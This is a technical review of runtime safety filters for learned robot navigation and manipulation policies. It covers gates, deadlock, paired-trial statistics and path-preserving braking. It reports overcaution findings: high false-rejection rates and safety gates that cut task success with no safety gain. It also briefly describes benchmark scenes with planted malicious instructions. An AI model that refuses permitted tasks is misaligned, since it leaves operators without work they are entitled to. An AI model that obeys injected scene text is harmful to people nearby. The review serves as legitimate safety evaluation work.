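These results are weak evidence for how the filter would work with a learned policy. The baseline was a classical planner that recalculated the shortest path twice a second, and its map included the forbidden zones, so it was already planning routes around them. A camera-based policy that had always driven through the charging area would keep steering that way, so filter timeouts would probably be more common, and distribution shift could add to them. Yoo and colleagues tested their camera-only filter on learned policies, but only for avoiding collisions, not for avoiding hazards that a robot can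 drive over.

### Letting the camera model write the rule

Operators will not see every spill, so the robot has to recognise some of them itself. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), the robot receives only general safety guidelines, and a vision-language model works out the rules from what the camera shows. If there is a wet-floor sign, for example, the model can mark the area around it as unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image, projects the unsafe area onto a grid and passes it to a barrier filter.

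The simulations covered a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. In half of the 60 runs, a simple waypoint follower led the robot towards a violation, such as driving through a line of traffic cones. The other half needed no intervention.

| Source of the rules | Violations prevented | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied beforehand | 96.6% | 100% |
| Camera model during the run | 93.3% | 96.6% |
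| Language model before the run | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Physical obstacles only | 0% | 100% |

The camera model performed nearly as well as correct rules supplied in advance. The rules that a language model wrote before the run performed poorly, but that model had never seen the building, so the result is not evidence against rules written by the site itself. A site that knows where its chargers are should write Rule 1 itself and use the camera model only for unforeseen hazards.

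The camera model usually failed by recognising the hazard too late, in an image taken after the robot had already broken the rule. It took 4.1 seconds per answer on average, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 4.1 m. Hazards were also harder to locate than to name, and errors in the depth measurements created "ghost obstacles" that blocked harmless tasks. On a real Spot robot, success fell to 86.6% for both kinds of task. One failure came from an overly strict rule, and the others came from placing a constraint wrongly or misidentifying an object.

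A zone with a sharp edge is also a crude description of many hazards. *CRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an object's kinetic energy, the energy it could release by falling, the severity of contact with it and its heat, then uses the combined score to adjust how the filter steers around it. The demonstration took place in a simulated restaurant, again with a waypoint controller. The method estimates mass from an object's appearance and dimensions, so it can't distinguish a full drum from an empty one.

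### When no route makes the task safe

All these systems assume that the robot can make the task safe by moving differently. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the limit of this assumption with two robot-arm examples. An arm can carry coffee around a laptop instead of over it, but no path makes it safe to heat a metal cup in a microwave. The paper's system therefore first decides whether to reject the task, and builds a region for the arm to avoid only if it accepts the task.

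Too much caution is a serious risk at this step because a false rejection means the whole task fails. With a free-form prompt, GPT-4o had a false-rejection rate of 79.8% and missed 25.0% of hazards. When Sosa Guzmán and colleagues made it choose from a fixed set of safety functions, the rates fell to 0% and 7.5%. GPT-6 had no false rejections with either method and missed less than 4% of hazards. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more hazards with the fixed functions (23.6%) than without them (0.7%), so a site has to test the model and the prompt together.

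Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, go further and check every step of a task. Their robots are arms run directly by general AI models, which look at camera images and propose one action or skill after another. LEASH adds three gates:

- The task gate reviews the instruction before planning starts and can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each proposed action. If it rejects one, the AI model has to propose another or give up.
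- The commit gate pauses a longer skill just before an operation that may be irreversible, currently opening the gripper or pouring.

Each gate sends the current images and the proposal to a fast decision model, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The task and action gates require a score above 0.5. The commit gate requires only a score above 0.3, which seems lenient for irreversible steps, and operators of a site handling solvent would probably want a higher threshold. The gates and the AI model in control share a written policy of 13 safety rules.

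Zhu and colleagues tested this on RoboRisk, their set of 92 simulated and 13 real tasks. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. Others need a safer route, or become dangerous when a hand or a pet suddenly appears. Some tasks include notes in the scene with malicious instructions, and others require the robot to remember an earlier fact, for instance that a pan is hot. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Each entry gives the result without and with LEASH.

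| AI model in control | Harm, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harm, real arm | Safe success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0.0% | 79.0 → 80.8% | 15.4 → 0.0% | 69.2 → 84.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4% | 72.1 → 78.6% | 38.5 → 0.0% | 46.2 → 84.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8% | 75.0 → 79.7% | 15.4 → 0.0% | 61.5 → 84.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7% | 23.2 → 51.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
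| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23.1 → 0.0% | 53.8 → 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.9 → 38.5% | 23.1 → 53.8% |

Harm fell for every model, and the simulations are solid evidence of this, with 276 runs per entry. The real arm did each task only once, and a true harm rate of about 20% could still produce no harm in 13 runs. The table also can't isolate the gates' effect, because the models without LEASH weren't given the 13 rules either. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been given the rules, refused the rest themselves.

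Safe success differs slightly from task completion because refusing a harmful instruction counts as a success. With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's safe successes rose from 218 to 223 of 276 simulated runs. The model gained ten successes on harmful instructions but lost eight on the memory tasks, where its safe success rate fell from 67% to 49%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate on the memory tasks fell from 62% to 49%. Neither model had caused harm on these tasks without LEASH, so the drop brought no measurable gain in safety.

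Some of the excess caution is unrelated to the gates. The four models that scored 84.6% on the real arm completed 11 of 13 tasks safely. The two tasks they failed, with or without LEASH, involved a knife near a person's hand, represented by a mannequin. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started at once.

### Rules about handling

A motion filter works with positions and speeds. A robot that pauses in front of a fire door and one that sets its drum down there can both be stationary at the same position, so no limit on motion can allow the first and forbid the second. A rule against leaving the drum there has to apply to the command that releases it.

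The same applies to picking up and opening drums. The Washington Administrative Code requires people to make sure that drums are sound before moving them. For a robot, this means not lifting a drum until somebody has inspected it. A site might also forbid opening any drum near the chargers or setting one down in the public corridor. Under one of LEASH's 13 rules, earlier approval of a grasp or route does not cover releasing the object, because the spot may have become unsafe in the meantime.

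Many of these rules need a gate but not an AI model. If the site's database records inspections, a few lines of code can block the lift command until the entry exists, with the same result every time. A camera-based gate is more useful for conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a wet patch under the drum or a foot where the drum is about to land. It will also make mistakes. *HazardArena* (2026), which tested learned policies for robot arms, found that a vision-language safety layer has the same blind spots as its model. LEASH's commit gate covers only gripper opening and pouring, so a site would have to add unscrewing a lid.

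Rejecting an action helps only if the robot can propose a different one. The AI models in Zhu and colleagues' tests can read the gate's decision and look for a safer action. A camera-based navigation policy has no input for that decision, and while the robot stands still in front of an unchanged view, it may keep proposing much the same path. On a delivery robot, the gates therefore fit best before and after the drive, when the robot accepts a destination, lifts the drum and sets it down, because there they don't alter the policy's driving commands. They would also be too slow to check those commands, because each gate call takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, and at 1 m/s the robot would travel up to 2 m before the answer arrived.

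## Measuring whether the baseline behaviour was preserved

A safety gate that takes two seconds to respond changes a delivery even if it approves every step, because the robot arrives later. When runs with an overlay differ from runs without it, the cause may be the overlay's corrections, its delay or chance. An engineer can separate these causes by repeating the same trials under several conditions and comparing runs with the same starting point.

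### The same starts under three conditions

Each trial needs a fixed starting position, goal and load. In a simulator, the engineer can also fix how people move and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. The robot then runs every trial under three conditions:

- **Policy alone:** there is no overlay.
- **Silent overlay:** the overlay computes its answer at every step, but the robot executes the policy's command anyway.
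- **Active overlay:** the overlay decides the final command.

A difference in results between the policy alone and the silent overlay comes from delay or another side effect of running the software, while a difference between the silent and active overlays comes from the corrections.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, used a silent overlay as the reference for some simulated robot-arm tasks. In a separate check on 200 pairs of runs, the silent overlay changed the safety result of one run and did not change whether any run succeeded. But a simulator can wait while the overlay computes, unlike a real robot. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, gave a real arm 30 seconds to open a lunch box. The arm completed 20% fewer control steps with their overlay active than without it.

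Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so luck can affect whether a run succeeds. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* for π0.5, a large pretrained policy for robot arms, on four simulated tasks. Without a fixed seed for the policy, three runs from the same start included both successes and failures on 39% to 60% of starts, depending on the task. When they fixed the seed on one task, all three runs had the same outcome on each of 100 starts.

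If the seed can't be fixed, the engineer should run the policy alone twice and use the second run as a placebo. In the same study, an overlay took over for a few dozen steps whenever the arm seemed stuck. On a hammering task, it turned 63.5% of the failed runs into successes and 29.1% of the successful runs into failures. The corresponding figures for a plain re-run of the policy were 43.2% and 36.8%. The overlay therefore lost fewer good runs than a re-run did, but without the placebo, the 29.1% would have looked like damage caused by the overlay.

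The net effect doesn't depend on the placebo. If the baseline succeeds in a share b of runs, and the overlay rescues a share ρ of the failures and breaks a share β of the successes, the success rate changes by

ρ(1 − b) − βb

Here b was 0.54, so the change was 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135, a gain of 13.5 points. For the re-run, the same formula gives zero.

A real robot's surroundings change between sessions, so identical starts aren't enough to make trials comparable. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8 after an unrelated change to the lab, although the starting conditions were identical. The engineer should therefore alternate trials with and without the overlay in one session instead of testing each on a different day.

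### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Intervention share | Steps at which the robot executes something other than the policy's command, divided by all steps |
| Size of correction | Average difference between the executed and the proposed command at those steps |
| Path deviation | Average distance from the path with the overlay to the nearest point of the baseline path |
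| Time | Time from start to goal |
| Success | Share of runs that reach the goal |
| Safe success | Share of runs that reach the goal and never break the rule |

The **intervention share** is easy to log but is a poor guide to benefit or harm. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones whose learned policy adjusts their speed to keep them apart while interference corrupts their satellite positioning. At its most cautious setting, a filter on the policy's actions overrode almost every decision when interference was low, yet near misses were about as common as without the filter. By contrast, Bolla's overlay departed from the policy's first choice at only 4.9% of decisions on one benchmark, and the share of runs without a violation rose by 23.5 percentage points. A learned filter rarely returns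 a command exactly unchanged, so its intervention share also depends on how large a change must be to count. Yoo and colleagues count a command as unmodified if it changes by less than 0.05, in a measure that combines acceleration and turning rate.

The **size of correction** can be misleading because the effect of a correction depends on where it happens. An extra 0.1 radians per second for one second turns the robot by about 6°. Over the next 10 m, this moves it 1 m to the side, which could take it into a different aisle. Braking from 1 m/s to a standstill is a far larger correction, but in an empty corridor it may delay the robot by only two seconds.

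**Path deviation** should measure differences in where the robot goes, regardless of when it gets there. If a robot travelling at 1 m/s waits four seconds for a person and then continues along its usual route, it will stay 4 m behind the baseline run, although the paths are identical. Some deviation is necessary, since a robot that used to cut through the charging area has to go another way to obey Rule 1. The engineer needs the deviation between two runs of the policy alone as a reference.

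Average time can hide failures if it covers only successful runs. In one unfamiliar simulated environment in *SAFTER*, a competing method called SEA-Nav reached the goal in 14.2 seconds on average, while SAFTER took 28.1. But SEA-Nav succeeded in only 50.6% of runs, compared with 88.6% for SAFTER. If each failure counted as 60 seconds, the averages would be about 37 seconds for SEA-Nav and 32 for SAFTER. In a harder environment, SEA-Nav never reached the goal, so it had no average time.

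An average time that counts each failed run as taking the full time limit can hide a slowdown. Yoo and colleagues define time this way, with a limit of 50 seconds in simulation. In a real library, with ten runs per condition, their filter raised the number of successes for one policy from five to eight and reduced the average time from 33.4 to 29.0 seconds. If the same limit applied there, successful runs took about 17 seconds without the filter and 24 with it, and the average fell only because fewer runs failed.

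*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) avoids both problems for robot arms by plotting the share of tasks completed by each point in time and counting an unrecoverable failure as taking infinite time. For paired navigation runs, it is simpler to report the extra time on starts where both runs reached the goal, and the number of starts where only one did.

Success rate alone does not show whether a robot followed the safety constraints. Römer and colleagues report that, without their path-preserving filter, policies on a real arm succeeded in about 80% of runs but had a safe success rate of 0%. Counting only violations is also inadequate, because a robot can avoid most of them by standing still. In Yoo and colleagues' simulated lobby, a filter called NeRF-CBF raised one policy's share of collision-free runs from 65% to 76%, but its success rate fell from 65% to 22% and more than half of the runs timed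 out.

Safe success should be the main figure because it counts only runs that meet both the safety and success requirements, but it doesn't show why a run failed. Feng and colleagues count perception timeouts and filter timeouts separately, which helps because each kind needs a different fix.

### The cost of the rule and the avoidable loss

In a constructed example, a site tests Rule 1 on 200 deliveries of solvent. The policy alone reaches the dispatch bay in 180 runs, but in 60 of those it cuts through the charging area. Its safe success rate is therefore 120 out of 200, or 60%. With the overlay, 150 runs arrive, all within the rule, so safe success is 75%. The pairs might look like this:

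| Result with the policy alone | Runs | Arrived with the overlay | Did not arrive with the overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived and obeyed the rule | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Arrived but broke the rule | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Did not arrive | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Safe success rose by 15 points, while raw success fell by 15. To find out how much of that fall is due to the rule itself, the engineer needs a planner that takes the rule into account from the start. Suppose the best compliant planner completes 170 of the same deliveries:

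- Cost of the rule: (180 − 170) / 200 = 5 points
- Avoidable loss: (170 − 150) / 200 = 10 points

This split depends on the quality of the planner. If a better planner completed 175 deliveries, the loss due to the rule would fall to 2.5 points and the avoidable loss would rise to 12.5. The rule therefore accounts for at most 5 points of the loss, and at least 10 points were avoidable. However, the planner has a full map, which a camera-based policy lacks, so improving the policy or the overlay may not recover all 10 points.

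The best test of whether the overlay preserved good behaviour is the 120 runs in which the policy already reached the goal without breaking the rule. The overlay should have left these runs alone, but with it, 12 of them (10%) no longer reached the goal safely. Obeying the rule didn't require these losses, because the policy had already reached the goal from the same starts without breaking it. The overall rise in safe success doesn't show them because 42 other runs improved.

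The silent overlay and the placebo help to explain the 12 broken runs. If some of them also fail with the silent overlay, delay is a likely cause. If the policy has no fixed seed and a re-run loses 8 of the 120, the corrections may account for only about four of the 12. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the effects of chance, because the first correction changes the robot's position, and the same random draws then lead to different movements.

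### Rescued and broken runs on robot arms

Two studies of robot arms count paired runs in this way. Crosby and colleagues designed their overlay to help the policy complete its task rather than to enforce a safety rule. When a learned monitor estimates that the policy has stopped making progress, a planner tests actions in a learned model of the scene, executes a short correction and returns control to the policy. They tested the overlay on π0.5 with 3,000 simulated pairs across ten kitchen tasks. Both runs in a pair had the same start and seed, so they were identical until the monitor first triggered the planner.

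The monitor fired in 94% of the runs that the policy alone would have failed and in 16% of those it would have completed. The overlay rescued 369 runs and broke 102, which raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. The broken runs make up about 5% of the baseline's successes, but roughly three in ten of the 350 or so successes in which the monitor took over unnecessarily. When a takeover was needed, it rescued the run a little less than half the time.

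The results also varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. When the arm had to open a drawer, the overlay rescued 86 runs and caused 5 to fail. When it had to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the overlay rescued 9 and caused 12 to fail, because the learned model sometimes predicted a firm grasp where there was none and the arm knocked the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues also adapted an existing safety filter to these tasks. On a second bottle task, it rescued 7 runs and caused 80 to fail. Its fallback had learned to stay in states from which the goal could still be reached, which helped little once the arm had already gone wrong.

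Bolla counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the arm pushed an object that wasn't part of the task, pressed too hard or tilted what it was carrying. At each decision, the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, and a safety filter tests it in an exact copy of the simulator. If the copy predicts a violation, the filter tests 15 more proposals from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also considers two short lifting motions.

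The filter raised safety in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 points. Success fell most for π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 benchmark, from 88% to 83%, but safe success over the same 200 pairs rose from 62% to 81.5%. An operator who looked only at success would have rejected the filter, although it made many more runs acceptable. These gains depend on a perfect copy of the world, which no warehouse robot has. The filter also needed 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot executes a quarter of a second of motion per decision.

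Bolla then replaced the exact copy with learned models and found that recognising danger and choosing a safer action are different abilities. Bolla measured recognition by how often a model rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Five models that saw the proposed actions scored between 0.78 and 0.86. A sixth that saw only the state of the scene also scored 0.86, so the scores mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was. When the five models had to rank 16 proposals for the same situation, they scored only 0.55 to 0.56.

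A model for the solvent robot could fail in the same way. It might learn that the door of the charging area is dangerous and flag danger there every time, but its score would not help the filter choose between turning left and driving straight on. An overlay built on this model would have an excellent detection rate but could still cause many runs to fail. Engineers should therefore test separately how well the model distinguishes between actions, by comparing its scores for several actions from the same state.

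Choosing a safe proposal also requires more precise information than recognising an unsafe one. When Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator's copy by a median of 2.35 mm, recognition still scored 0.95. But when the first proposal was unsafe and a safe one was available, the filter picked a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% before the shift and 28% by chance.

If the fallback is good, how the system chooses an action matters less. When Bolla's filter skipped the ranking and considered only the two lifting motions, its safety gain with π0.5 was within 0.8 points of the full filter's on one benchmark and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, though, success fell by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. Similarly, on Sheng and colleagues' hammering task, moving the arm back to an earlier position gained 14.9 points, compared with 13.5 for their learned corrector.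 A test of a complex navigation overlay should therefore also include plain braking, to check whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

### How many pairs are enough

An overlay can break only runs that the baseline completes without violating the safety rule. If it breaks a share β of these runs, the chance of seeing no broken run among m of them is (1 − β)^m. For β = 5%, this chance falls below 5% once m reaches 59. If the baseline completes 60% of its runs safely, getting 59 such runs takes about 100 pairs of runs with and without the overlay. This calculation assumes a fixed seed, so that rerunning the policy without the overlay would give the same result.

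Estimating the breakage rate takes more runs than noticing a problem. In the example of 200 deliveries, 12 broken runs out of 120 are compatible with a true breakage rate from about 6% to 17%.

McNemar's test can show whether an overlay does more good than harm. It considers only the pairs whose results differ. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives the exact version for small samples. If an overlay made five successful runs fail and no failed runs succeed, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six such failures and still no new successes, it would be 0.031. In a test with ten pairs and six successful baseline runs, the overlay would have to make all six fail for the result to be significant evidence of harm.

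The number of pairs needed to detect a difference Δ in the success rate depends on d, the share of pairs whose results differ. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, Arkhangelskiy gives the approximation

N ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

For a 5-point difference, the formula gives about 310 pairs if the results differ in 10% of pairs and 780 if they differ in 25%. Larger differences need far fewer pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 for a 20-point difference. Pairing also saves many runs. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, while the formula gives about 155 pairs if the results differ in 20% of them.

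Engineers can reduce the number of runs further by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, provided they use a test designed for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents such a test for success-or-failure results, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to more detailed scores, such as partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports one case where scoring progress reduced the number of trials needed from 80 to 18.

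Real-world navigation tests are usually much smaller than these calculations require. Yoo and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of policy, filter and scene, and CARE reports ten for each robot and policy. *SAFTER* reports 30 per map. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports an unusually large 100 runs per method, but these are five repeats of the same 20 tasks. Robot-arm tests are also small. In Arkhangelskiy's survey of 13 papers, 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Such samples can reveal a large drop in collisions, but they are too small to show that an overlay preserves good runs. If the baseline does well in six of ten paired runs, an overlay that breaks 10% of good runs has a 53% chance of breaking none of the six.

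## How corrections lead a frozen policy astray

Counting broken runs shows how much harm an overlay does, but an engineer who wants to repair it has to know how those runs failed. The robot may stop at the edge of a zone, move back and forth in front of it, continue a plan that the filter interrupted, or get lost after the filter stops acting. The engineer can distinguish these failures using only a log of the robot's positions, the commands the policy proposed and the commands the robot executed.

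### Standing still at the edge

Suppose the policy keeps commanding 1.0 m/s straight at the charging area. The barrier filter limits the robot's approach speed to αh, where h is the distance to the edge. With α = 1 per second and a start 1 m away, the distance shrinks to 37 cm after one second, 5 cm after three and less than 1 cm after five. The robot obeys Rule 1 but never goes round the area. With α = 0.4 per second, as the heavy drum requires, the robot takes 12.5 seconds to get as close as it did in five, and it still doesn't go round.

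Control theorists call this deadlock. Any sideways motion in the policy's commands would move the robot along the edge, but a robot that can't move sideways depends on the policy to turn it away.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a deadlock can also attract robots that start well to one side. Their simulated robot could move in any direction, and the only obstacle was a disc near the goal. The controller corrected sideways error much more strongly than forward error. Whenever the robot slid a little way round the disc, the controller pulled it back behind, and even a run that started far away ended there. A policy that has learned to drive through the door of the charging area could behave similarly, turning right again to reach the door whenever the filter pushes the robot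 left.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that make the smallest correction to an existing controller. They proved that any unwanted resting points lie on the edge of the safe set. For a robot that can move in any direction, these are the points where the controller pushes the robot straight into the zone. Their positions don't depend on α or the choice of barrier function, so tuning the filter can't remove them.

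If a controller would reach its goal from anywhere without the filter, a single closed zone on an open floor always creates an odd number of resting points. When there is only one, the robot slides past it if it is slightly offset, but when there are three, one of them traps robots that come near it. Mestres and colleagues also describe a zone with an inward bend that creates such a trap for every controller of this kind. These results are for controllers that respond only to the current state, so they apply only loosely to a policy that uses camera images and a short history.

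Several papers change the filter to avoid deadlock. Reis and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the controller from pushing straight at the obstacle, and all the simulated runs they show then reach the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) presents a program that removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set and some on its edge. Both methods need a mathematical function that measures progress towards the goal, which a camera-based policy doesn't provide. If a site has neighbouring closures, their combined effect also matters, and *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives the conditions for deadlock when there are several zones, possibly overlapping.

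In the log, a deadlocked robot's proposed speed stays high while its executed speed falls to zero, and the filter remains active until time runs out. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) checked for standstill in simulated tunnel flights by drones that used a classical planner. Of 201 flights that ran out of time, 94% had a median speed below 0.05 m/s over the last 20 seconds.

Learned navigation policies also timed out more often in tests with a filter, though the tests don't always show why. Across Yoo and colleagues' simulations, average success rose from 49% without a filter to 77% with the reference filter and 74% with the camera-only one, while timeouts rose from 4% to 15% and 12%. On the real robot, the camera-only filter raised successes from 37 to 62 of 90 runs and timeouts from 2 to 9. Yoo and colleagues attribute the added timeouts to slower driving in crowded areas. NeRF-CBF stops the robot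 when none of its sampled commands passes the check. It made the imitation policy time out in more than half of its lobby runs, but the same combination timed out in only 3% of library runs, so a low timeout rate in one building is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

A filter can also work against something the policy does on purpose. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a learned policy that may steer the robot close to obstacles to give its handler more room. A filter applied after the policy reduces the robot's forward speed near an obstacle, down to zero at a critical distance. The policy can therefore bring the robot to places where the filter is most likely to stop it.

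### Moving back and forth

Suppose the fallback controller backs the robot away from the charging-area door until there is 0.5 m of free floor, then returns control to the policy. The camera view is much the same, so the policy will probably head for the door again. At 0.25 m/s in each direction, a cycle takes four seconds, and the robot can repeat it 75 times in five minutes. In the log, the intervention share is about one half and the speed keeps changing sign. The distance driven grows, but the robot gets no closer to the goal.

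According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters either pass the policy's action or correct it, depending on whether a safety margin exceeds a threshold. One way to stop rapid switching near that threshold is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback takes over at one distance and returns control only at a larger one. If a person was in the way, the path may be clear by the time the policy resumes. If the obstacle is a closed zone, the robot still alternates between the policy and the fallback, and each cycle takes longer.

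Mestres and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large α rules out endless cycles in systems with two state variables. A delivery robot has at least three: two position coordinates and a heading. Their paper gives a three-variable example in which the cycle persists for every α. Even where the theorem applies, the drum's limit of α = 0.4 may be too small.

### Plans cut off halfway

Many policies plan a sequence of actions and execute several of them before using a new observation. Suppose a navigation policy plans to drive straight for one second at 0.5 m/s and then turn left into an aisle. Halfway through the straight segment, the filter stops the robot for half a second to let a person pass. If the software keeps issuing commands on the original schedule, the robot starts the turn 0.25 m too early and may hit the end of a shelf.

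In the log, the robot makes a planned turn in the wrong place shortly after an intervention. The software can discard the rest of the plan and request a new one, or track progress by distance instead of time. Requesting a new plan is simpler, but the policy then has to plan from a standstill, which its training may not have covered.

### Getting lost after the last correction

Drift is harder to recognise because the filter may have been inactive for some time when the run fails. The executed commands then match the proposed ones, but the robot's path has left the area the baseline runs covered. An engineer can see this by drawing both sets of paths on the floor plan.

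In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a barrier filter reduced the success of two pretrained policies on a real robot arm. In every run, an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path. The policies had learned from demonstrations in which obstacles were present but never in the way. Each entry covers 20 runs.

| Policy | Task | Success without filter | Success with filter |
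|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Put sponge into basket | 30% | 5% |
| π0.5 | Close drawer | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Put sponge into basket | 35% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Close drawer | 70% | 40% |

Every run without the filter hit the obstacle and none with it did, so the filter raised safe success from zero in all four rows, even where it reduced raw success. π0.5's successes on the two tasks combined fell from 15 to 2 out of 40, too large a drop to be chance. GR00T's fell from 21 to 16, which could be chance. With the same filter, policies trained on more varied demonstrations succeeded in 65% to 90% of runs, so most of π0.5's loss was avoidable. Because results differed between the two models, a site can't assume that a filter that worked with one policy will work with another.

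### Braking along the policy's own path

If pushing the arm aside causes drift, a filter can avoid it by changing only the arm's speed. Römer and colleagues developed such a filter for robot arms, called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering). It slows or stops the arm along the path that the policy has planned:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of actions. Software turns them into waypoints and computes the fastest trajectory through all of them that the arm can follow.
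2. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of that trajectory and adds a stopping motion along the same path.
3. It calculates which space the arm could occupy during this motion and which space a person could reach in that time, allowing for measurement errors and sensor delay.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm executes the piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching a person, contact is allowed below an energy limit.

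The policies in the real-world tests received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that moving slowly would not itself be unfamiliar.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS in simulation on three standard tasks while a ball moved across the table. They ran each task 100 times per method. PACS had two versions, one that forbade contact while the arm was moving and one that allowed gentle contact. Where their results differed, the results table shows both.

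| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one action at a time | 94–97% | 26–33% | 0–4% | 41–44% |
| PACS, whole sequences | 93–97% | 80–85% | 30–38% | 69–72% |

The two rows without a filter show the effect of PACS's trajectory conversion separately from its braking. Converting the policy's actions into joint trajectories reduced average success from 91% to 70%. With the filter on, success was 69% to 72%, so the braking did no measurable harm. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the conversion loss on the Square task to small errors in translating hand positions into joint angles. A site that uses both parts of PACS would still lose about 20 percentage points relative to the original controller.

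The barrier filter also controlled the arm through converted joint commands, so its fair baseline is 70%, not 91%. Its success rate was still 66 points below that baseline. Some of PACS's advantage may come from planning whole sequences, because PACS reached only 41% to 44% when it treated each action separately. Interrupting the sequence made no difference on the easy Lift task but caused almost every run on Square to fail.

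A real arm sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and fed a printed face. Success averaged 79% with the filter off and 80% with PACS, and no run with PACS broke a safety constraint. The policies produced joint movements directly, so they didn't need the error-prone translation. In a separate sorting test without a person, the arm succeeded in 93% of runs both with PACS and with the policy's actions sent straight to the controller, and it was 14% faster with PACS.

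Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier filter only on the sorting task. Over 30 runs each, PACS succeeded in 80% and the barrier filter in 43%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. PACS kept the arm on its path, while plots of the arm's movements showed that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region covered by the training data. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds.

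### When waiting is enough

Path-consistent braking suits Rule 2. When a person comes within 2 m, the loaded robot slows to 0.5 m/s on its planned path and speeds up again once the person has passed. Rule 2 doesn't require the robot to stop, so the rule can't cause a deadlock on its own. If somebody stands in the middle of the aisle, a collision filter will stop the robot, but people usually move on.

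The engineer still has to check that the policy's training covered slow driving. Yoo and colleagues' policies receive the robot's speed as an input. ViNT receives a short history of images, which are nearly identical when the robot stands still. Neither design has the protection that Römer and colleagues built into their policies, so the result from those policies may not apply here. A simple test is to stop the robot at random points on an empty route and count how often it still reaches its goal.

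Rule 1 is different because the charging area never moves, so the robot would stand in front of the door for as long as the policy planned a path through it. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave static ones to future work on replanning. Huang and colleagues likewise object that braking along a path can't help when the robot has to leave it.

### Closing the zone before the policy sees it

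The remedy for Rule 1 is to change the policy's goals. The route planner should treat the charging area as closed, so that every intermediate goal leads around it. If the policy follows a chain of photographs, someone may have to take new ones along the detour. The goals then no longer direct the policy toward the door, and the filter acts only if the robot strays. The filter is still necessary because the local controller can depart from the planned route, as in Chae and colleagues' Nav2 setup.

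Kim and Kim's drone flights give some idea of how much each layer contributes. Their keepout zone was a safety margin around the tunnel walls, which grew during the flight as fog made the map less certain. They flew the same 189 combinations of start and conditions with each setup:

| How the software treated the keepout zone | Flights that entered it | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
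| Not at all (fixed 0.3 m wall clearance) | 183 | 99 |
| As an obstacle in the planner | 27 | 126 |
| In the planner, with a braking check on each plan | 7 | 126 |
| In the planner, with a command filter | 10 | 128 |
| In the planner, with both | 8 | 132 |

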